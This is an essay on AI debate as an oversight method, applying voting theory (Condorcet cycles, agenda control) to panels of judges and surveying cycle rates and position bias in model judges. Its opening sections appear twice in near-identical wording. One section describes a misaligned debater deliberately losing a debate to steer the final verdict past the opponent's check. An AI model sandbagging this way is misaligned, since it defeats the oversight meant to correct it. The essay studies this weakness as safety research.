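# Voting rules and the choice of candidate answers in AI debate

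## How AI debate reaches a verdict and where the agenda enters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than the people who oversee them. Two models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone decides which model argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to train models. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of, which stops working once raters cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for showing the rater faults in the first model's argument.

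Most research on debate is about whether the judge reaches the right answer. Another problem arises when several judges decide together among more than two answers. One majority may prefer cutting fares to building homes, another building homes to repaying debt, and a third repaying debt to cutting fares. The verdict then depends on which answers someone listed and the order in which the judges compared them. Voting theorists have studied this problem since the eighteenth century and have devised many defences against it, but almost all of their evidence concerns votes on paper, legislatures and people in laboratories, so applying it to AI debaters is mostly inference.

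### The debate game

The simplest version of debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a "zero-sum" reward), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

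The judge works from a plain instruction, such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Once training is over nobody needs to run the debate, because a model that has learned to open with answers that survive attack can simply give its answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state the hope behind this: if the game rewards honesty, the models may acquire honesty through training. (Researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote on it themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, keep the two apart, and only debate before a judge matters here.)

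Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not the full case for every destination. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

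AI debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory. If the debaters play perfectly and the judge can carry out only short computations, debate can settle any question that a computer could solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. These include far more questions than the judge could settle by checking one unopposed proof. But the judge in this theorem is a single fixed procedure that returns "true" or "false".

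The holiday example relies on a similar assumption, that a best destination exists. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a debater who opens with anything but the best one loses to an opponent who names a better one, so both have reason to name the best. A single judge with a consistent ranking always has a best destination, but a group of judges who vote may not.

### Why several judges, and why more than two answers

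The 2018 proposal mentions one reason to use a group of judges. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, and a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges might reduce this bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

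Until recently, experimenters nevertheless used only one judge per debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried panels, which combine the verdicts of several judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when the researchers pooled individual verdicts by majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence. The pooled figures come from a reanalysis of verdicts collected for other purposes, so they are encouraging but not decisive.

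Panels of AI judges did worse. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to start from true or false beliefs about the topic, went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Seven copies did not reliably beat three, probably because copies of one model make the same mistakes, and a vote can cancel only mistakes that differ. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy on one test of a small model was 46.3% with a single judge, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

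All of this treats disagreement among judges as error, assuming that there is a right answer and that a panel is better at finding it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which lists the benefit of pooling raters as an open question, likewise assumes that each output has a quality that could in theory be known. Many of the questions people might bring to an advanced AI system don't fit this assumption. Judges who have followed every argument about a city budget can still disagree, because some care more about bus fares and others about housing. On such a question, the panel represents the people whose preferences ought to count, and replacing it with one judge would leave the decision to that judge alone.

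Questions of this sort rarely have only two answers. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that three separate yes-or-no issues produce eight possible outcomes. If the issues involve sums of money, the possibilities are nearly endless. Someone has to cut them down to a list the judges can handle, called the candidate set. Each item on it is a candidate answer. Debate experiments have mostly avoided the problem by fixing two answers in advance.

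### Pairwise majorities and cycles

A debate has two sides, so the obvious way to handle more than two answers is to debate them in pairs and have the panel vote on each pair. Answer X *beats* answer Y if a majority of the panel prefers X to Y. An answer that beats every other answer in the candidate set is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the French philosopher who proposed judging alternatives in pairs.

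Condorcet also discovered that there may be no such answer. The results can form a *cycle*, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. This can happen even when each judge has a consistent ranking, because a different set of judges makes up the majority in each comparison.

A panel could compare every answer with every other in a round robin, which would take six debates for four answers. It could instead go down a list, comparing two answers, dropping the loser, and setting the survivor against the next answer until one remains. This takes only three debates. Voting theorists call this method the amendment procedure, and the US Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland use it for legislation.

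The *agenda* is the candidate set together with the order of comparison, though many voting theorists use the word for the order alone. *Agenda control* is the power to change the verdict by changing the agenda while the judges' preferences stay the same.

An agenda's influence also depends on how the judges vote. A judge who votes *sincerely* picks whichever of the two answers they prefer at each step. A judge who votes *strategically* considers what later steps will produce, and may vote against the answer they prefer now to get a better final result. Sincere voting is the natural starting point for AI debate because the judge's instructions concern the current debate.

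### Eleven judges and a city's surplus

A city has a budget surplus and asks how to spend it. There are four candidate answers:

- **A**: cut public transport fares
- **B**: build housing
- **C**: repay debt
- **D**: build the same housing scheme, but with fewer homes

After the debates, the eleven judges on the panel rank them as follows.

| Judges | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, D, C |
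| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

These rankings settle all six possible comparisons.

| Comparison | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 8–3 |
| B and C | B | 8–3 |
| C and A | C | 6–5 |
| A and D | A | 8–3 |
| D and C | D | 8–3 |
| B and D | B | 11–0 |

Fares beat housing, housing beats debt and debt beats fares, so A, B and C form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. D is a reduced version of B, and every judge prefers B, so it is hard to see how a sensible procedure could choose D.

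Suppose the panel first compares B with A. A wins 8–3, and B is eliminated. A then loses to C 6–5, and C loses to D 8–3. The city therefore builds fewer homes, although all eleven judges prefer B to D. The panel never compares the two because B is eliminated two rounds before D enters. This can happen even when every debater is honest, every judge votes sincerely and the count is correct.

D can win only with this order of comparisons. It beats only C, so it must come last and face C, and C is still in contention at that point only if A has already eliminated B. If the panel had compared A with C first, then brought in B and then D, B would have won.

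The example illustrates a general result by Nicholas Miller, which *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) recounts. Miller proved that under sincere voting, an answer can win the amendment procedure in some order exactly when it belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside the group. Here A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so the top cycle contains all four answers and each wins in some order. Miller uses a three-voter version of the same pattern to show that the top cycle can include an answer that every voter ranks below the same other answer.

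The problem is worse when the options vary along several dimensions, as they would if the city could split its surplus among fares, housing and debt in any proportion. Under weak assumptions about preferences, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that everyone ranks below some alternative.

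These theorems establish what a determined agenda-setter could do, but two studies give good reason not to read them as forecasts. Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Limits on Agenda Control* shows that, in the kind of setting McKelvey studied, it is much easier to steer a vote towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it. Bredereck and colleagues examined 135 sets of real rankings, mostly with three or four options, and found that changing the order of the agenda could rarely change the winner. None of these rankings came from panels judging AI debates, so the finding may not hold for them.

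### What strategic judges would do

If the eleven judges had voted strategically, D would not have won. In the second vote, between A and C, the three judges who rank C first can see that C would then lose to D, their last choice. If they vote for A instead, A wins 8–3 and then beats D by the same margin. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, reports the general theorem that when each vote eliminates one answer and voters look ahead in this way, the result is never an answer that they all rank below the same alternative.

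Looking ahead is a real protection, but I would not rely on it for training AI. Judges must know the rest of the order and have a good idea of one another's preferences. More seriously, their votes no longer record which answer they found better, which is the information training needs. The order can also still affect the result. If the panel takes the answers in the order A, B, D, C, judges who look ahead will vote unanimously for B over A in the first round, even though eight of them prefer A, and B goes on to win.

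## How AI debate reaches a verdict and where the agenda enters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that can answer questions their human overseers cannot. Two models argue for competing answers to such a question, and a judge decides which argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of, which stops working once raters cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for pointing out faults in the first model's answer.

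Most research on debate is about whether the judge reaches the right answer. A different problem arises when several judges decide together among more than two answers. One majority may prefer cutting fares to building homes, another may prefer building homes to repaying debt, and a third may prefer repaying debt to cutting fares. The verdict then depends on which answers someone put on the list and the order in which the judges compared them. Scholars of voting have known about this problem since the eighteenth century and have devised many defences against it, but almost all of their evidence concerns votes on paper, legislatures and people in laboratories, so applying it to AI debaters is mostly inference.

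### The debate game

The simplest version of debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a "zero-sum" reward), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

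The judge works from a plain instruction, such as to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Once training is over nobody needs to run the debate, because a model that has learned to open with answers that survive attack can simply give its answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state the hope behind this: if the game rewards honesty, the models may acquire honesty through training. (Researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote on it themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, keep the two apart, and only debate before a judge matters here.)

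Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose, not the full case for every destination. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

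AI debate depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 proposal supports this claim by analogy with a theorem from complexity theory. If the judge can carry out only short computations and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question that a computer could solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that this class of questions is far larger than the class the judge could settle by checking one unopposed proof. But the judge in this theorem is a single fixed procedure that returns "true" or "false".

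The holiday example also depends on there being a single judge. If that judge can rank any two destinations, a debater who opens with anything but the best one loses to an opponent who names a better one, so both debaters have reason to name the best one. A single judge with a consistent ranking always has a best destination, but a group of judges who vote may not.

### Why several judges, and why more than two answers

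One reason to use a group of judges is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges might do better than a single judge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

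Until recently, experimenters nevertheless used only one judge per debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels, which combine the verdicts of several judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When the researchers combined individual verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The group results are encouraging but not decisive, because they come from a reanalysis of verdicts collected in other parts of the study.

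Panels of AI judges did worse. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to start from true or false beliefs about the topic, went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Seven copies did not reliably beat three, probably because copies of one model make the same mistakes, and a vote can cancel only mistakes that differ. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model's verdicts on one benchmark were right 46.3% of the time with one judge, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

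All of this treats disagreement among judges as error, on the assumption that there is a right answer and a panel is better than one judge at finding it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which lists the benefit of pooling raters as an open question, likewise assumes that each output has a quality one could in theory know. But on many questions people might bring to an advanced AI system, disagreement need not be error. Judges who have followed every argument about a city budget can still disagree because some care more about bus fares and others about housing. On such a question, the panel represents the people whose preferences ought to count, and replacing it with one judge would give that judge the decision.

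Questions of this sort rarely have only two answers. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that three separate yes-or-no issues produce eight possible outcomes. If the issues involve sums of money, the possibilities are nearly endless. Someone has to narrow them to a list the judges can handle, called the candidate set. Each item on it is a candidate answer. Debate experiments have mostly avoided this problem by fixing two answers in advance.

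### Pairwise majorities and cycles

Debate has two sides, so the obvious way to compare more than two answers is to debate them in pairs and have the panel vote on each pair. Answer X *beats* answer Y if a majority of the panel prefers X to Y. An answer that beats every other candidate answer is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the French philosopher who proposed judging alternatives in pairs.

Condorcet also discovered that there may be no such answer, because majority preferences can form a *cycle*, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. This can happen even when each judge has a consistent ranking, because a different set of judges makes up the majority in each comparison.

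A panel could compare every answer with every other in a round robin, which would take six debates for four answers. Going down a list would take only three. The panel compares two answers, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the next answer until one remains. Voting theorists call this the amendment procedure, and the US Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland use it for legislation.

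The *agenda* is the candidate set and the order of comparison, though many voting theorists use the word for the order alone. *Agenda control* is the power to change the verdict by changing the agenda, without changing the judges' preferences.

How much an agenda can influence the verdict also depends on how the judges vote. A judge who votes *sincerely* picks whichever of the two answers they prefer at each step. A judge who votes *strategically* considers later steps and may vote against the answer they prefer to get a final result they like better. Sincere voting is the natural starting point for AI debate, since the judge's instructions concern the debate in front of them.

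### Eleven judges and a city's surplus

A city has a budget surplus and asks how to spend it. There are four candidate answers:

- A: cut public transport fares
- B: build housing
- C: repay debt
- D: build the same housing scheme, but with fewer homes

After the debates, the eleven judges on the panel rank them as follows.

| Judges | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
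| 3 | C, A, B, D |

These rankings settle all six possible comparisons.

| Comparison | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 8–3 |
| B and C | B | 8–3 |
| C and A | C | 6–5 |
| A and D | A | 8–3 |
| D and C | D | 8–3 |
| B and D | B | 11–0 |

Fares beat housing, housing beats debt and debt beats fares, so A, B and C form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. D is a reduced version of B, and every judge prefers B, so it is hard to see how a sensible procedure could choose D.

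D can still win if the panel compares the answers in a certain order. Suppose it starts with B and A. A wins 8–3, and B is eliminated. A then loses to C 6–5, and C loses to D 8–3. The city builds fewer homes, although all eleven judges prefer B to D, because B was eliminated two rounds before D was introduced. The judges all voted sincerely, the count was correct, and every debater may have been honest.

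D can win only this way. It beats only C, so it has to come last and be compared with C, and C is still in the running at that point only if A has already eliminated B. If the panel had compared A with C first, then brought in B and then D, B would have won.

The example illustrates a general result that Miller proved in the 1970s, as Bredereck, Chen and colleagues recount in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015). Under sincere voting, an answer can win the amendment procedure in some order exactly when it belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside the group. Here A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so the top cycle contains all four answers and each of them wins in some order. Miller later used a three-voter version of the same pattern to show that the top cycle can include an answer that every voter ranks below the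 same alternative.

This problem gets worse when the options vary along several dimensions, as they would if the city could split its surplus between fares, housing and debt in any proportion. McKelvey proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that, under weak assumptions about preferences, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

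These theorems establish what a determined agenda-setter could do, but there is good reason not to read them as forecasts. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that it is much easier to steer a vote towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it in the kind of setting McKelvey studied. Bredereck and colleagues examined 135 sets of real rankings, mostly with three or four options, and found that changing the order could rarely change the winner. None of these rankings came from a panel judging an AI debate.

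### What strategic judges would do

The eleven judges would have avoided D if they had voted strategically. In the second vote, between A and C, the three judges who rank C first can see that C would go on to lose to D, which they like least. If they vote for A instead, A wins 8–3 and then beats D by the same margin. *Sequential pairwise voting* (Osborne, 2025) gives the general theorem that when each vote eliminates an answer and the voters look ahead in this way, the result is never an answer that everyone ranks below the same alternative.

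This protection has serious drawbacks for training AI, though. Judges must know the rest of the order and have a good idea of one another's preferences. More seriously, their votes no longer record which answer they found better, which is the information training needs. The order also still has some effect on the result. If the panel takes the answers in the order A, B, D, C, judges who look ahead will all vote for B over A in the first round, even though eight of them prefer A, and B goes on to win.

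### Ordering, adding and leaving out

Someone who cannot change the order of comparisons may still control which answers are on the list. Suppose the list has only A and B, and A wins 8–3. Somebody then adds C, and the panel compares A with C first. C beats A, B beats C, and the city builds housing. Adding C changes the outcome even though C loses and no judge has changed their mind about A and B.

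Leaving an answer out is even more powerful in this example, because it works without any control over the order. If C is left off the full list, A beats both remaining answers, and if A is left off instead, B beats the other two.

*On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) analyses the addition and deletion of candidates as problems in their own right. Its motivating example is a parliament, where a strategic controller may decide which bills and motions are eligible for a vote. The distinction matters for AI debate because a defence against control of the order in which answers are compared may do nothing about control of which answers are listed. A round robin, for example, leaves no order to manipulate but still omits any unlisted answer.

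How much the order matters also depends on the procedure. Under the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins in every order. Many continental European parliaments instead use the successive procedure, in which members consider the options one at a time and accept the first that a majority prefers to all those still to come. In Yang's example, three voters rank four options *abcd*, *dabc* and *bcad*. Option *a* beats each of the others head-to-head. But if the voters consider *a* first, they reject it because only one of them ranks it above all the others, and they end up with *b*.

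### When a debater would want this power

Under the 2018 reward, a debater gains only from winning its own debate, so it has no stake in whether the city builds homes or repays debt. Given the order of comparison, it might pick the side more likely to win, but it would argue equally hard for either D or A. Irving and colleagues count it as a strength that debaters may choose what to argue for and earn no reward for fooling the judge.

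A debater with aims of its own may behave differently. Suppose training has left a model with a preference for D. The model gains if B loses to A in the first round, so if it is assigned to argue for B, it may argue badly on purpose. The zero-sum reward penalises the model for losing that debate, but losing it could help the model get the final verdict it prefers.

The 2018 proposal relies on the opponent to keep a misaligned debater, one whose aims conflict with its overseers', in check. If Bob proposes a harmful answer or tries to manipulate the judge, Alice can win by pointing this out. This check doesn't catch agenda control, because there is no false statement to refute and a warning about what will happen two rounds later doesn't help Alice win unless the judge's instructions reward it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw is useful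 only if the judge recognises it as one. A judge comparing B with A has little reason to think about D. Alice also may not want to give the warning. Developers can run both debaters from the same model to keep them evenly matched, and if both copies prefer D, neither has a reason to object to the order.

So far this argument rests on reasoning from incentives. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, for instance, the researchers wrote the statements and assigned the sides, so the debaters had no agenda to influence. But agenda control does not require a misaligned model. An official who favours the smaller housing scheme and sets the order of the debates could get D chosen even if all eleven judges vote sincerely and the debaters are honest.

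## What judges are asked, how often cycles occur, and what it costs to find them

A voting rule can use only what the judges report, and organisers can collect their judgments in two ways. They can hold a separate debate on each pair of answers and have the panel vote after each one, or they can hold a single debate on all the answers and then have each judge rank them from best to worst.

Separate debates keep the two-player game of the 2018 proposal, in which a debater wins by exposing the faults of one opponent. But each debate brings different arguments, so even a single judge can produce a cycle, preferring fares to housing after one debate, housing to debt after another, and debt to fares after a third.

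Judges who rank the answers cannot contradict themselves in this way, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Rankings also save work, since organisers can calculate every pairwise majority from them, as in the example of the eleven judges. But a debate among four gives debaters different incentives from a debate between two. A debater who exposes a fault in one rival's answer helps the other two rivals as well as itself, so it may leave that work to them. It may also join them in attacking whichever answer is ahead. The theorem behind the 2018 proposal covers only two players with opposed interests, so it does not apply to four. A four-way debate also devotes a smaller share of the argument to each pair of answers.

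Rankings can also hide a judge's indecision. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a 2025 paper, reports far less intransitivity (verdicts that form a cycle) when a model scores each answer separately than when it compares two answers. Single scores always fall into some order, so part of this consistency may come from the format rather than from firmer opinions.

### The number of debates

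Comparing *k* answers one after another takes *k* − 1 debates, and a round robin takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2. Hearing each pair in both speaking orders doubles either figure.

| Procedure | Debates | 4 answers | 10 answers | 10 answers, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | *k* − 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| One after another, then a check on the survivor | at most 2*k* − 3 | 5 | 17 | 34 |
| Round robin | *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 | 90 |

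An eleven-judge panel that heard all 90 debates would give 990 verdicts.

The method in the middle row uses fewer debates to find out whether there is a Condorcet winner. If one exists, it is the last answer left after the eliminations. The panel can check whether that answer is a Condorcet winner by debating it against the answers it has not yet met, of which there are at most *k* − 2. If it loses any of these debates, there is no Condorcet winner. The check does not show how the other answers compare with one another, and rules for choosing a winner from a cycle often need that information.

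In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) propose another way to reduce the number of comparisons needed for leaderboards of AI models. They compare a new model with others close to its estimated level, much as in a Swiss chess tournament, so placing it on a leaderboard of 20 takes about five comparisons instead of 19. This works well when the existing models already form something close to a ranking. If the new model falls within a cycle, its place could depend on which models it was compared with.

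### How errors make cycles

Suppose each majority verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On a question of values, "wrong" means different from the verdict the panel would give after considering all the relevant arguments. A round robin among four answers requires six verdicts, so the chance that all are right is 53% (0.9⁶). With ten answers it requires 45, and the chance falls below 1% (0.9⁴⁵).

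Not every error changes the winner. For the panel to recognise a Condorcet winner, only that answer's own comparisons must be correct, which happens 73% of the time with four answers and 39% with ten. If the panel compares answers one after another, the order matters again. With ten answers, a Condorcet winner that enters last needs one correct verdict and wins 90% of the time, while one in the first debate needs nine and wins 39% of the time. The first two places are equally risky, and each later place is safer than the one before. Unreliable verdicts therefore give the person who sets the order some influence even when there is no cycle to exploit.

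Errors can also produce a cycle that is not in the judges' considered views. Suppose those views put A first, B second and C third. A mistake about only A and B, or only B and C, swaps two neighbours. A mistake about only A and C creates a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Mistakes about both pairs of neighbours, with A and C judged correctly, also create a cycle. At an error rate of one in ten, the probability of a false cycle is 0.081 + 0.009, or 9%. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so a round robin would produce about eleven false cycles on average.

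These figures assume that every comparison is equally error-prone. Judges err more on close calls, which often only swaps two adjacent answers in the ranking, so errors may create fewer cycles than these figures suggest. Errors can also hide real cycles. In the city example, debt beats fares by 6–5, and if one judge who preferred debt chose fares by mistake, fares would look like a Condorcet winner.

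### Cycles in elections and surveys

Real elections rarely contain cycles. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined ranked ballots and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. One of the American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

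Surveys also suggest that cycles are rare. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used ratings of parties and candidates to reconstruct the preferences of 424,413 survey respondents across 253 elections in 59 countries. They found a cycle that left no Condorcet winner in only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Of 8,099 sets of three options, five formed cycles. They argue that cycles are rare because most voters judge parties by ideological distance, so relatively few rank a party in the middle last.

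Barbaro and Kurella also show why narrow majorities seldom create a cycle by chance. In their 2017 Dutch sample, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by eight. A cycle would arise if the Greens overtook D66 and nothing else changed, or if both narrow results reversed while D66 still beat the Greens. Barbaro and Kurella examine the second case and find that only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that would help reverse both results, so a new sample would almost never include enough extra people with that ranking. This protection depends on collecting rankings, which tie a person's three preferences together, whereas votes in separate debates can go wrong independently.

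A panel judging AI debates may be less likely than a national electorate to have a Condorcet winner, because the panel is small and the answers may differ in several ways at once. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, and only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. The rest include ties as well as cycles, but ties cannot occur when an odd number of judges must each choose a side. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of its varied collection, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option never lost but tied at least once.

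Longer lists of options are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences follow a standard political model. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty.

Finding a Condorcet winner on a panel does not show that the wider public would prefer the same answer. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter and colleagues drew samples from German, French and American election surveys. The samples rarely contained cycles, but the researchers treat whether a sample's majority matches the population's as a separate question. If judges stand in for a city's residents, it matters both whether the judges' preferences form a cycle and whether their majority matches the residents'.

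### Cycles in one model's verdicts

Most experiments with model judges count cycles in a single judge's verdicts, not in the majority verdicts of a panel. The judges also read finished texts rather than debates. The results are therefore better evidence of the quality of each vote than of how often a panel would deadlock.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle. Yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and when one model judged fluency, two-thirds did. Eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, so even a low rate per set can produce cycles in many documents. The share of documents with a cycle is the relevant figure for someone choosing among eight answers.

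The cycle rate also depends on the judge and on how close the answers are in quality. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two responses better followed an instruction, and averaged the judgments over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three competing models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in both cases, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

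Most of these judges are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones may do better. Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably prevent cycles, though. In the 2025 comparison of scoring methods, it made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more intransitive.

Asking the same judge again removes a cycle only if the cycle came from random error. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items from lists of 50, varying the wording and the order. If a model had one underlying ranking plus random noise, and usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as reliably. The models broke this condition more than such noise could explain, even with wording and order held fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose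 a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may mix several consistent rankings, much as a panel does. If so, some of a single judge's cycles would resemble Condorcet's. But not all of them would reflect disagreements about values, because the models were also inconsistent when comparing city populations and the half-lives of atoms.

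Averages can hide such contradictions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, but only eight did so with at least 90% probability on every pair. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When each model's answers were averaged, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets. The study took each verdict from the model's first word, before any reasoning, so the finding applies most directly to snap judgements. Still, a judge's good average record is weak evidence that its verdicts on a particular question are consistent with one another.

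### Speaking order

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers changed 12% to 32% of verdicts on one benchmark, depending on the judge, and the weakest judge changed most often. The direction of the effect varies. A panel in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) chose the answer it saw first 77.8% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference. Across 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B).

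Someone who knows a judge's habit could therefore help the answer they favour by choosing who speaks first. In a live debate, the order may also determine who has the last word, and experiments on finished texts do not measure the effect of that.

If a judge hears a debate in both speaking orders and picks a different answer each time, its verdict is unstable. On any question with a right answer, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but the flip does not show which. According to *Who Judges Matters*, balancing the orders removes the position effect but also weakens the measured preference. For example, a judge that always picks the first speaker gives each side one vote.

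Organisers may not need to repeat every debate. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of a model that returns probabilities instead of text, reversing the order changed 37% of verdicts when the chosen option had a probability below 50%. It changed none of the 12,103 verdicts with a probability above 95%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends reversing a sample of near-ties to check for the effect. This suggests holding a second AI debate only when the first was close, if the judge's confidence is as informative there.

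### Why more of the same judges do not help

Adding judges corrects errors if the judges make different ones. Eleven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time. If errors in different debates are also independent, a round robin among four answers is then error-free 61% of the time. If all eleven judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time and the round robin is error-free only 12% of the time.

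Panels of models lie between these extremes, often close to the worse one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent votes on a panel of *n* judges as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On one benchmark, nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

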